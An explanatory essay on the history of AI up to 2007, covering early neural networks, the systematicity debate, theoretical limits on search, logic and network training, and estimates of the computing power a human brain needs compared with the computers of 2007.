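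At Carnegie Mellon University, Dean Pomerleau trained a network to steer a converted Chevrolet van. *ALVINN* describes how the network took a camera image of 30 × 32 points and a coarser image from a laser range finder, and chose among 45 steering directions. After training on 1,200 computer-drawn pictures of roads, it drove the van 400 metres along a path through a wood, in sunshine, at half a metre per second. The university's hand-programmed system drove the same course twice as fast, on a faster computer, but had taken many months to develop and tune, while the network had trained in half an hour. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that a later version learned in under five minutes by watching a human driver.

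At a fork in the road, the original ALVINN could favour both branches at once and waver between them. It had no map or destination, so it had no basis for choosing a branch.

Yann LeCun's team at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained a network of about 1,000 units to recognize handwritten digits from US envelopes, using 7,291 images of 16 × 16 pixels, as Karpathy recounts in *Deep Neural Nets*. With so few examples, a network that connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next can easily fit the training images and fail on new ones. The team therefore built constraints from the task into the network's structure (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989, *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*). In this design, called a convolutional network, each hidden unit took input from only a small patch of the image, and units covering different patches shared the same weights, so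 a stroke detector learned in one corner worked everywhere in the image.

The network misread about 5% of 2,007 test digits. Two people who tried the same set misread 2.5% on average, according to the encyclopedia article *MNIST database*. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, also from 1989, reports reducing errors to 1% by rejecting the 9% of digits that the network classified with the least confidence. By the late 1990s a successor was reading millions of bank cheques a day. This was a commercial success for machine learning, though people had supplied the knowledge that a stroke is the same wherever it appears.

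### Longer memories and deeper networks

Speech and text arrive in sequence, rather than all at once like a digit. A recurrent network handles sequences by feeding its units' outputs back in at the next step. Rumelhart and colleagues had already shown how to train one by treating every step as another layer with the same weights. In practice, the error signal usually faded before it travelled back many steps.

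In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a remedy called long short-term memory, or LSTM. Its memory cells carry a number forward unchanged from step to step, and trained "gates" control when the network writes to a cell or reads from it. In tests, small LSTM networks could use information from more than 1,000 steps earlier. The test tasks were all artificial, such as adding two marked numbers in a long series of random ones. By 2006 Alex Graves and colleagues had trained an LSTM network that recognised speech sounds somewhat better than the standard statistical models they compared it with.

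That same year Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto found a way to train networks with several hidden layers. They trained the bottom layer to model the images without labels, then trained the next layer on the bottom layer's outputs, and so on. They used backpropagation and labels only at the end, to adjust the whole network. This brought the error rate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for the best ordinary backpropagation network that ignored the layout of the image. The difference was about 40 of the 10,000 test digits. The method mattered more as evidence that deep networks could be trained and could learn from unlabelled data.

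### Small networks and simpler rivals

| Network | Adjustable weights | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mark I perceptron, 1960 | 512 | A handful of shapes |
| Family trees, 1986 | About 600 | 100 facts |
| NETtalk, 1987 | 18,629 in the standard version | 1,000 to 20,000 words |
| ALVINN, late 1980s | About 36,600 | 1,200 drawn images |
| Bell Laboratories digit reader, 1989 | 9,760 | 7,291 digits |
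| Its successor LeNet-5, 1998 | About 60,000 | 60,000 digits |
| Hinton's deep network, 2006 | About 1.7 million | 60,000 digits |

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion weights, about 100,000 times as many as Hinton's network.

At these sizes, networks often had little advantage over simpler methods. The main rival in the 1990s was the support vector machine, which compares each new example with stored ones by a fixed formula instead of learning layers of features. Its training always finds the one boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes, whereas a network can settle on different weights each time it is trained. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) compared many methods on MNIST. A support vector machine had an error rate of 0.8%, as did LeNet-5 when its training set included artificially distorted digits.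 In the 2007 PASCAL contest, the leading programs for recognising objects in photographs combined hand-designed features with support vector machines.

This explains why a sensible researcher in 2000 might have given up on neural networks. It is weaker evidence that networks were a poor idea, because learned features should matter most when a task is complicated and examples are plentiful, and recognizing handwritten digits is a simple task with only 60,000 examples to learn from.

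Each of these networks also did only one job, and none could take instructions. A child who hears that the *k* in "knee" is silent can immediately use this to read "knife", whereas NETtalk could learn the pattern only through repeated small changes to its weights. People could tell symbolic programs things, but those programs could hardly learn.

McClelland (2009), a leader of the 1980s revival, reviewed this record in *Is a Machine Realization of Truly Human-Like Intelligence Achievable?* and found breadth most lacking. In his example, an expert bridge player has a contract that looks easy, but notices that another expert has stayed to watch. The player wonders why, works out the one unlikely thing that could go wrong, and guards against it. McClelland's own bridge program could not have done this even with the spectator's presence as an input.

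### Could a network think that Mary loves John?

Some critics thought that making networks larger would not solve the problem. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". They called this property systematicity. A symbolic program has it automatically, because it can put either name in either place in the formula loves(*x*, *y*), but a network might learn one sentence and be unable to represent the other.

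The family-tree network illustrates Fodor and Pylyshyn's worry because it has separate units for Colin as the person in the question and Colin as the answer. Nothing in the design identifies the two units as representing the same boy. Training the network on the fact that Colin has an aunt called Jennifer therefore does not directly teach it that Jennifer has a nephew called Colin. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that someone could build a network with systematicity, but they argued that it would be a symbolic system implemented in units and connections, so connectionism would be a theory of the mind's hardware and not of thought.

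Paul Smolensky, a connectionist, replied that a network can represent structure without containing separate symbols. In his scheme every word and every role is a list of numbers. Let John be (1, 2), Mary (3, 1), the role of lover (1, 1) and the role of loved one (1, −1). Multiply each number in a word by each number in its role, and add up the results for the sentence:

- John loves Mary: (1, 1, 2, 2) + (3, −3, 1, −1) = (4, −2, 3, 1)
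- Mary loves John: (3, 3, 1, 1) + (1, −1, 2, −2) = (4, 2, 3, −1)

The two sentences get different patterns, and no single number in either stands for John, but one can still recover him. Multiplying each pair of numbers in the first pattern by the lover role and halving the total gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the pattern for John, who is the lover. In 1990 David Chalmers trained a network to turn patterns for active sentences into patterns for passive ones without taking them apart first. It also worked on sentences outside its training set.

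Fodor replied that showing a network *can* have systematicity does not explain why every human mind does. This was a fair criticism of the networks of the time, since Smolensky had designed his scheme by hand and Chalmers's sentences used a tiny vocabulary. But the 1988 paper's argument that networks could never handle structured thought without built-in symbols has not held up, because later language models learn from text alone to tell who loves whom. McClelland was closer to the truth in still expecting, in 2009, that symbolic thinking would emerge from networks with no symbols in them.

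### Which ideas already existed in 2007

If AI was waiting for new ideas, the methods behind its later successes should mostly date from after 2007.

| Idea | When it appeared |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970s, widely known from 1986 |
| Momentum (each weight change carries over part of the last one), weight decay and connections that skip layers | All in the 1986 paper |
| Convolutional networks | 1980s |
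| A network that learns a game by playing itself | 1992, for backgammon |
| Gated memory (LSTM) | 1997 |
| Predicting the next word from learned lists of numbers for words | 2003 |
| Training on unlabelled data first and on the task afterwards | 2006 for deep networks |
| Better starting weights for deep networks | 2010 |
| Dropout (switching off random units in training, so that the network relies less on any one) | 2012 |
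| Attention (learned weights for how much each part of the input matters to each other part) | 2014 |
| Normalising the signals between layers, and very deep networks built around skipping connections | 2015 |
| The transformer, a network built mainly from attention | 2017 |

Nearly all the basic principles of learning are in the older part of the table. Most of the newer entries make large networks quicker or more reliable to train. Attention is the best candidate for an idea the field was missing, because it gives a network a general way to relate distant words. The transformer, which is built on attention, also processes all the words of a text in parallel during training, which suits modern chips.

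MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) attributes the 26-year gap between the 1986 paper and the breakthrough in image recognition to a lack of computing power. The same article notes that backpropagation works best with huge amounts of data, so a shortage of examples would explain the delay equally well. Researchers in 2007 also did not know that a network trained only to predict text becomes much more general when it is very large, a discovery not listed in the table. Bengio's group in Montreal had published a next-word network in 2003, but nobody could have discovered this effect of size without training far bigger ones.

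## What mathematics showed about search, logic and learning

A proof can sometimes show what a bigger machine would do without anyone having to build it. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, mathematicians and computer scientists proved results about search, logic and neural networks that people have since cited as reasons why AI stalled. These results rule out less than people often think.

### Search and the combinatorial explosion

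A program that plans by search tries out sequences of actions until it finds one that reaches the goal. If it can choose among 10 actions at each step and the goal is 20 steps away, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. A computer that checks a billion sequences a second would need about 3,200 years to check them all. A computer ten times faster would need about 320 years, but if the goal were 21 steps away, it would need 3,200 years again.

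Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. The General Problem Solver suffered from it, and the British mathematician James Lighthill made it his main criticism of the field in a 1973 report.

The explosion also weakens the argument that if only speed were missing, a correct program should already have existed and run slowly. A searching program could be correct in every detail and still take too long for anyone to see it succeed. A builder can wait for a program that runs a thousand times too slowly, and perhaps a million times. But a computer that checks a billion sequences a second can check every sequence of up to 13 steps in one day. After a million days, or 2,700 years, it has only reached 19 steps.

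A better method can help far more than a faster computer. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026), a survey of formal results, treats a chess game as 80 moves with about 35 choices at each, which gives some 10¹²³ possible games. But once a program has found one strong reply to a bad move, it doesn't need to look at the other replies. In the best case this trick, called alpha-beta pruning, halves the exponent, leaving a little over 10⁶¹ games to search in chess. In a two-player game with 10 choices at each of 20 moves, the same saving would cut the search from 3,200 years to less than a minute.

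Even 10⁶¹ is too many to search, so chess programs look only some way ahead and then use a formula to estimate who is winning. The explosion rules out blind search over long sequences on any computer, but not search by a program that can tell what to ignore. In chess, a formula that counts pieces can supply much of that judgement, but nobody had a formula for judging a child's progress in getting a biscuit down from a high shelf.

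Around 1970, Stephen Cook and Richard Karp showed that many search problems are linked, so that a quick general method for any one of them would give a quick method for all the others. Solutions to these "NP-complete" problems are quick to check. Here "quick" means that the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the problem's size. One example is to decide whether some setting of *n* true-or-false variables makes a logical formula true. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. Whether a quick method exists was still unknown in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026).

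Many researchers went further and wrongly assumed that the time needed must grow exponentially with *n*. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method, found by one of the company's own models, that solves a standard version of the problem in time whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. According to Voss's *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (2026), the method is faster than trying everything only on problems with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables, so it has no practical use for a planning program.

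The same month, Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, overturned a related belief, that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of *n* numbers takes about *n*² steps, as the standard method does. The new method takes about *n* to the power 1.9992. People had believed a faster method was impossible partly because many had looked for one and failed, but Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) points out that such failures are not mathematical evidence. It is therefore safer to say that nobody in 2007 had a practical general shortcut than that none could exist.

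### Logic and the things nobody mentions

A program that plans with logic has to know what its actions do. Take a robot that has to fetch a cup from a cupboard, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. The robot might have this rule:

- After the robot moves an object to a place, the object is at that place.

Suppose a robot knows that a cup is blue and a teapot is on the stove, and has a rule that moving an object to a place puts it there. If it moves the cup to the table, it can deduce that the cup is now on the table, but not that the cup is still blue or that the teapot is still on the stove, because the rule does not exclude changes to these things when a cup is moved.

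The obvious repair is to add rules called frame axioms, such as "if an object had a certain colour before the robot moved it, it has the same colour afterwards". Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a robot that has *M* actions and tracks *N* properties needs almost *M* × *N* of these rules. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 rules. The frame problem is how to represent what stays the same without writing them all.

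The robot's rule about moving things is also not quite true, because the robot can't move the cup to the table if the cupboard is locked, the cup is stuck to the shelf or the gripper is broken. Nobody can list in advance every condition an action needs in order to work, because somebody can always think of another. This is called the qualification problem. McCarthy's *Circumscription* gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other.

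McCarthy also imagined giving the missionaries and cannibals puzzle to a dunce, who proposes to walk half a mile upstream and cross by a bridge. When told that there is no bridge, he suggests a helicopter. After hearing the solution, he objects that the boat might have a leak. The wording of the puzzle doesn't rule out any of these possibilities. The General Problem Solver could solve the puzzle only because a person had already written a description that left out bridges, helicopters and leaks.

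People deal with both problems by assuming things are normal until they learn otherwise. Ordinary logic cannot do this, as the example of Tweety the penguin showed, so in the late 1970s researchers began to develop "non-monotonic" logics, which can. McCarthy's version, circumscription, lets a program assume there are no obstacles except those it can deduce from what it knows. The robot then concludes that it can move the cup, and withdraws the conclusion if it learns that the cupboard is locked. Similarly, a single default rule, that facts stay true unless something is known to change them, can replace the 100,000 frame axioms.

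Logics with default rules proved hard to get working even on tiny examples. *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) describes a story in which somebody loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person with it. The default rule is that things stay as they are. The intended conclusion, that the person dies, requires one exception to this rule. But there is also only one exception if the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the person survives. The logics treated the two outcomes as equally good, so a program using them could not conclude that the person dies.

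One remedy was to prefer the story in which exceptions happen as late as possible. Hanks and McDermott objected that the real theory of reasoning lay in this preference, which people had to find and justify by other means, and that the logic was only a way of writing it down. The preference would also be wrong if years had passed between the loading and the shot. Researchers eventually found adequate solutions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical frame problem more or less solved, citing work from as early as 1997. No program with a child's common sense appeared in the following ten years, so the lack of a suitable logic cannot have been the only obstacle.

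A wider version of the problem was harder to solve. If there is a spoon in the cup, it moves when the robot moves the cup. Most symbolic programs updated only the facts that an action directly concerned, so they would still record the spoon in its old place. Checking every fact after every movement would take far too long for a robot that stored as much knowledge as a person has. The robot therefore has to work out which facts are relevant, and that depends on what it is doing. The fact that it can now fill the cup matters if it is making tea, while the bare patch of shelf matters if it is cleaning the cupboard.

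The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this led to an infinite regress. A program would need rules to tell it what is relevant in each kind of situation, but it could not recognise the situation without already knowing which features were relevant. Jerry Fodor held that anything might be relevant to anything else, and saw this as a fundamental barrier to explaining thought as computation.

These arguments are not theorems, and people are a partial counterexample because they overlook consequences all the time. A child who forgets about the spoon is still intelligent. Language models now usually pick out the facts that matter in an ordinary story, without any written rules of relevance. Dreyfus seems to have been right about programs that reason from stored sentences, but the barrier Fodor described did not apply to computation in general.

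### Why one layer was not enough

Networks also have limits, and the best-known one concerns a very simple task. Many staircases have a light with a switch at the top and another at the bottom. The light is on if exactly one switch is up. Logicians call this relation "exclusive or", or XOR.

Take a single connectionist unit with inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 1 if its switch is up and 0 if it is down. As before, its output is 1 if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise. To get all four cases right, the weights and the threshold must satisfy four inequalities:

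1. Both switches down, light off: 0 < θ
2. Only the first switch up, light on: *w*₁ ≥ θ
3. Only the second switch up, light on: *w*₂ ≥ θ
4. Both switches up, light off: *w*₁ + *w*₂ < θ

Adding the second and third inequalities gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ is greater than θ, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ is also greater than θ. This contradicts the fourth inequality. No weights satisfy all four inequalities, so the unit can get at most three of the four cases right, however long it is trained.

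Adding one hidden unit fixes this. The hidden unit turns on only when both switches are up, and it connects to the output with a weight of −2. With *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 1 and a threshold of 1, the output unit receives 0, 1, 1 and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 in the four cases, so it turns on only when exactly one switch is up.

The proof therefore applies only to networks without a hidden layer. By 1989 mathematicians had shown that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as desired. The number of units needed may be enormous, and the theorem gives no way to find the weights. Still, after this result nobody could blame the failures of connectionism on what networks were unable to represent in principle.

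### Why training can be hard

In the late 1980s Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, studied how hard it is to find the weights for about the smallest network that has a hidden layer. The network has any number of on-off inputs, two hidden units and one output unit, and all three units switch abruptly at a threshold. They proved that deciding whether any choice of weights gets every example in a given list right is NP-complete. Unless all NP-complete problems can be solved quickly, no training method can always decide this quickly as the number of inputs grows.

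Their proof turns another NP-complete problem into a set of training examples. Imagine a teacher who wants to split a class into two teams so that no group of friends ends up entirely on one team. The network gets one input for each child, and it has to learn the following:

- With all inputs off, the output is "yes".
- With only one child's input on, the output is "no".
- With the inputs of a whole group of friends on, the output is "yes".

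Suppose the output unit accepts an example only when both hidden units accept it. Each single child must then be rejected by at least one hidden unit, and the children a unit rejects form a team. A child whom both reject can go on either team. If a unit rejected every member of a group separately, their weights would all be so negative that it would also reject the whole group, which is not allowed. Weights that fit every example therefore give the teacher a valid split. Blum and Rivest added a few more examples to stop the output unit from combining the hidden units in other ways.

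This result is about the worst case. Any training method will fail on some sets of examples, but those sets may look nothing like handwriting or speech. Blum and Rivest also left open whether the result held for units with a smooth curve, and noted that a different network might make a hard problem easy. In one of their examples, training a small network is NP-complete, but a perceptron can learn the same examples quickly if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs. This makes the perceptron the larger machine, since with 100 inputs it would need about 5,000 more.

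Settling for imperfect weights does not always help, at least in theory. Stephen Judd had earlier proved that for some networks the problem remains NP-complete even if the network has to get only two-thirds of the examples right. More recently, Abrahamsen's *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* showed that finding weights with a total error below a given limit is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which is probably harder still. Engineers nevertheless train networks with hundreds of billions of weights. Their networks are far larger than those in the proofs, and their examples come from the world rather than being chosen to make training hard. Worst-case hardness is therefore a poor explanation of why AI had not got further by 2007.

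### How the training signal fades

Deep networks had a more practical problem. At each layer, backpropagation multiplies the error signal by a weight and by the steepness of a unit's curve, *y*(1 − *y*). The steepness is greatest when *y* is 0.5, and even then it is only 0.25. Setting the weights aside, ten layers multiply the signal by at most

0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000095,

or about one millionth. If the units' outputs are at 0.9, the steepness is 0.09 and ten layers leave less than one ten-billionth. The lowest layers, which should be learning the basic features, hardly change at all.

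Larger weights do not reliably keep the signal from shrinking. A weight of 4 would cancel a steepness of 0.25, but large weights tend to push a unit's output close to 0 or 1, where the curve is almost flat. If the product of weight and steepness stays above 1, the signal grows out of control instead. Sepp Hochreiter analysed the problem in 1991, and Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues did so in 1994. If a layer's weights can magnify a signal by at most ρ and the steepness is at most κ, each layer multiplies the signal by at most ρκ, so the signal shrinks exponentially with depth whenever ρκ is less than 1.

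This analysis applies only to particular curves and weights, so it does not rule out deep networks. The remedies turned out to be simple. A "rectified linear" unit outputs its total input when that is positive, and 0 otherwise. Its steepness is exactly 1 whenever it is active, so multiplying ten of these factors still gives 1. Better starting weights keep the rest of the product close to 1, and connections that skip layers give the signal a path around the multiplications.

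A programmer in 1990 could have added all three to a network in an afternoon. This is good evidence that the field lacked some ideas as well as computing power. It is less clear how much the ideas would have achieved then, because researchers with only a few thousand examples and a slow computer had little reason to train a ten-layer network.

### How many examples a learner needs

Other theorems concern how much data learning requires. Suppose somebody wants to learn an unknown function from examples, with an average error of no more than about 0.1, knowing only that the function is smooth, with limited curvature. A result that Charles Stone proved in 1982 implies that, ignoring constant factors, this takes about 300 examples if the function has one input, 10 million if it has ten and 10⁵² if it has a hundred. Statisticians call this growth the curse of dimensionality. Even a picture of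 16 × 16 points has 256 inputs.

Researchers have also proved limits on how much worse a trained program can do on new cases than on its training examples. Guaranteeing a difference below five percentage points takes about 3,200 examples for every weight in the network, according to a rough calculation in Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar's survey. The Bell Laboratories digit reader would have needed about 31 million examples by that standard, but it did well with 7,291.

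The theorems are correct, but they cover every task of a given kind, including ones with no useful pattern. Handwriting has a lot of pattern, and LeCun's team had built some of it into the network. The calculation shows only that nobody could have proved in advance that the digit reader had enough data. The lack of such a proof probably made neural networks look less respectable than support vector machines, which had better guarantees.

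### Could the limits together explain the failures?

Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar argue that these limits held AI back in combination. They distinguish limits on what a machine can represent, what it can compute or learn in a reasonable time, and what it can reliably learn from the available examples. In their view, an approach is in serious trouble when at least two of these apply at once, given the data and computing power its users have.

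Researchers who got past one limit in neural networks kept running into another. A single-layer network is easy to train but cannot represent XOR. Adding a hidden layer lets it represent XOR but makes training computationally hard in the worst case. The error signal used for training fades as more layers are added, and theoretical guarantees of generalization require more examples as the number of weights grows.

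AI went through two "winters", periods in which funding and confidence fell sharply. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar write in their survey that the theorems "did not by themselves cause the winters"; economics, hardware and the habits of research communities also played a part. They claim only that the leading methods were already fragile when the outside shocks came.

Even this modest claim is hard to test. Their central proposition is that if two of the limits apply, at least one of three bad outcomes must follow, but the outcomes mostly restate the limits. They acknowledge that the proposition reorganises known results and proves nothing new. A bigger difficulty is that two of the three limits, taken literally, also apply to later networks, including some of the field's most successful programs. Finding the best weights is still intractable in the worst case, and the classical guarantees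 are useless for a network with 175 billion weights. If the same limits applied to both the failures and the successes, something else must explain the difference.

McCarthy wrote in his 2007 guide that complexity theory was relevant to AI but didn't address the field's fundamental problems. He took the same view of the older theorems of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, who showed that in some areas of mathematics no algorithm can solve every problem. The physicist Roger Penrose had concluded that computers could never do what people do. McCarthy replied that people can't guarantee to solve every problem in those areas either.

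People cannot solve NP-complete problems quickly in general either. They often solve particular ones much faster than the general methods guarantee, and McCarthy suspected that this depended on features of the problems and of people's methods that nobody had precisely identified. Similarly, a three-year-old can fetch a cup, and usually notices the spoon, without ever having searched 10²⁰ plans or seen 31 million labelled digits. If her brain is a kind of machine, any theorem about all possible machines applies to it too, and so cannot explain why researchers failed to build a machine like it.

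## Estimates of the computing power a mind needs

Researchers who blamed slow hardware for AI's failures needed an estimate of how fast a computer would have to be to think like a child. By 2010 the best-known estimates ranged from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and the fastest computers of 2007 were within that range. The estimates are for adult brains, but a three-year-old's brain is already most of its adult size, so the difference is small compared with the spread of the estimates.

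### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec started from a piece of nervous tissue whose job he thought he understood. The retina, at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement as well as light, and sends the results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, compared it with the programs that robots used for the same job:

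1. The retina makes about a million detections per image and handles about ten images a second, which comes to 10⁷ detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec usually gave computer speeds in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and his estimate for the brain comes to 100 million MIPS. That is only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate one. His estimate is for efficient programs that do the work of thousands of neurons at a time without simulating each one.

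Moravec looked for support in chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would need about 3 million MIPS to do the same, which is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured that fraction. If it were one three-thousandth, the same match would support an estimate 100 times higher.

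The step from the retina to the whole brain is also doubtful. Anders Sandberg, who commented on the paper alongside Hanson, objected that the retina is flat and very regular, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute far more. Moravec admitted that the retina could be either more or less efficient than the rest of the brain. The estimate also depends on whether one scales by volume or by number of neurons. *Brain limits*, an essay by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, uses the number of neurons and arrives at 10¹² to 10¹⁴. Moravec preferred volume, because one neuron with ten thousand connections might do the work of many smaller ones.

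### Counting connections

The inventor Ray Kurzweil also estimated the computing power of the whole brain by scaling up from parts of it. One program locates sounds about as well as people do, using about 10¹¹ calculations a second. The brain regions that do this hold at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would need about 10¹⁴. Scaling up from a simulation of part of the cerebellum, which helps control movement, gave 10¹⁵. Kurzweil settled on 10¹⁶ to be cautious.

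He had reached a similar number by counting connections. In *The Singularity*, a talk published on Edge, a website for scientists and writers, he estimated that the brain's hundred trillion connections, all computing at once, perform 20 million billion calculations a second. That is 200 calculations a second for each connection, or one every five milliseconds, which was his estimate of how long a connection takes to reset.

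McClelland used the same method with larger numbers. He took the brain to have 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and assumed that each multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of the connection up to 1,000 times a second:

10¹⁵ × 1,000 = 10¹⁸ multiplications a second.

This is 50 times Kurzweil's count, because McClelland assumed ten times as many connections and had each one work five times as often.

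However, most synapses are idle at any given moment. If the average neuron sends one signal a second, and a program does a calculation only when a signal arrives, simulating the same 10¹⁵ synapses takes only 10¹⁵ operations a second. McClelland knew he was overcounting in this way, but he kept the higher figure because he had left out other things, such as how synapses change during learning.

### Later estimates and the computers of 2007

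The most thorough estimate since then is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain's abilities, "given the right software", and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ is needed. He gave less weight to estimates scaled up from the retina, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and partly because nobody knows how much computation would reproduce everything the retina does.

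More recent work has not narrowed the range. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reviewed what it would take to copy a brain's internal workings and called the hardware requirements "radically uncertain". A 2008 roadmap they cite gave estimates from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰, depending on how much biological detail the copy includes. The simplest common model of a neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond, and one that tracks charged particles flowing through the cell membrane can take over a thousand. Two later papers still rely on older figures. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ but acknowledges that the question "has no canonical answer".

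The very high figures matter less for a childlike intelligence, because a program could behave like a child without copying the chemistry of a child's neurons.

The world's fastest computer in 2007 was BlueGene/L, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. TOP500's *November 2007* (2007), a ranking of supercomputers, gives its speed as 478 trillion operations a second, up from 281 trillion in June. A good desktop computer with a four-core chip could reach about 50 billion operations a second at best, judging by the four-core chips in other machines on the list.

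| Estimate for the brain | Operations per second | One minute of thought on a 2007 desktop | One minute of thought on BlueGene/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 33 hours | 13 seconds |
| Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ | 2 weeks | 2 minutes |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | 4½ months | 21 minutes |
| McClelland | 10¹⁸ | 38 years | 35 hours |

Only the orders of magnitude in these figures are reasonably reliable, because an "instruction" is not quite the same as a FLOP, and the TOP500 list measures speed on a task that suits supercomputers unusually well.

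McClelland worked through a similar example with a petaflop computer, which does 10¹⁵ operations a second. IBM and Sun had announced that speed in June 2007, although no machine on the November list reached half of it. His estimate of 10¹⁸ operations a second is 1,000 times faster, so ten minutes of thought would take a petaflop computer 10,000 minutes, or about a week, which a patient researcher could tolerate.

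### A childhood at a thousandth of the speed

The one-week estimate assumes that the program already exists. If the program has to learn what a child learns, the computer also has to run it through the years of learning. At a thousandth of normal speed, five years of childhood would take 5,000 years.

If a correct learning program that ran a thousand times too slowly had started in 1957, it would have had 18 days of experience by 2007, and nobody could have told it from a failed program. The absence of a slow childlike intelligence therefore does not refute the hardware explanation, provided that such a mind has to learn and that the brain's computation is near the top of the estimated range. Artificial networks also take far more computation to train than to use. Carlsmith mentions an image classifier that took about a billion times more arithmetic to train than it needs to label one picture.

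A computer could get through a childhood's worth of learning in less time than a child, because it could skip the sleep and many machines could share the work. Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots on large computers and then copy the results into cheaper ones. Sharing the work shortens training but doesn't reduce the total arithmetic. The computation for a single childhood is probably too low an estimate, because researchers would have to try many designs that did not work.

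In October 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich finished simulating a network the size of a human brain, with 10¹¹ neurons and almost 10¹⁵ synapses, on a cluster of 27 processors, according to his account quoted in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*. One second of activity took 50 days, so the simulation was about 4 million times too slow, and five years of it would have taken some 22 million years. The network produced rhythms like those of a real brain, but it could not have learned anything lasting. Carlsmith notes that Izhikevich did not have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of the synapses, so his program had to work out the wiring again at every step. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about whether a brain-sized network could have grown into a mind.

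Running a mind through five years of childhood on BlueGene/L would take about 10,000 years by McClelland's estimate and a century by Kurzweil's, but ten years by Carlsmith's and only one by Moravec's. Moravec predicted in 1998 that the biggest supercomputers of a decade later would be "more than powerful enough". If his estimate is right, a fast enough computer already existed in 2007, and something other than speed must explain why nobody had used one to develop a childlike mind.

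Memory may be part of the reason. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes. IBM researchers used 8 terabytes to simulate a rat-scale cortex with 442 billion synapses on part of a BlueGene/L, about 18 bytes per synapse. At that rate, 100 trillion synapses would need 1,800 terabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the connections between chips are still the main obstacles to simulating large brains, more so than raw speed.

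### The computers that AI researchers had

Hardly anyone in AI could use the fastest machines. BlueGene/L ran scientific simulations for the US nuclear security agency, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Expanded BlueGene/L supercomputer sets new mark* (2007). Most researchers had ordinary computers. Even by Moravec's figure, a good desktop of 2007 would have needed 10,000 years to run a mind through its first five years of life.

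According to Moravec, computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a single AI program stayed close to 1 MIPS. In the 1970s most of the field used the PDP-10, which provided a little under 1 MIPS. The VAX and Sun-3 machines of the 1980s provided about the same. By Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, a program on a 1-MIPS computer would take three years to match one second of human thought.

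*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), a summary on Moravec's university website, explains why the computing power available to each AI program did not begin to rise until after 1990. AI projects of the mid-1960s had access to computers that cost $10 million. The typical price fell to $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 by the end of that decade. The field used the gains from better hardware to give more people their own computers. Power per program had reached several hundred MIPS by 1998.

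Moravec told Hanson that AI researchers had never had the money for a supercomputer, and that most of the few in existence were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes. McCarthy and others had also taught their students that they didn't need one.

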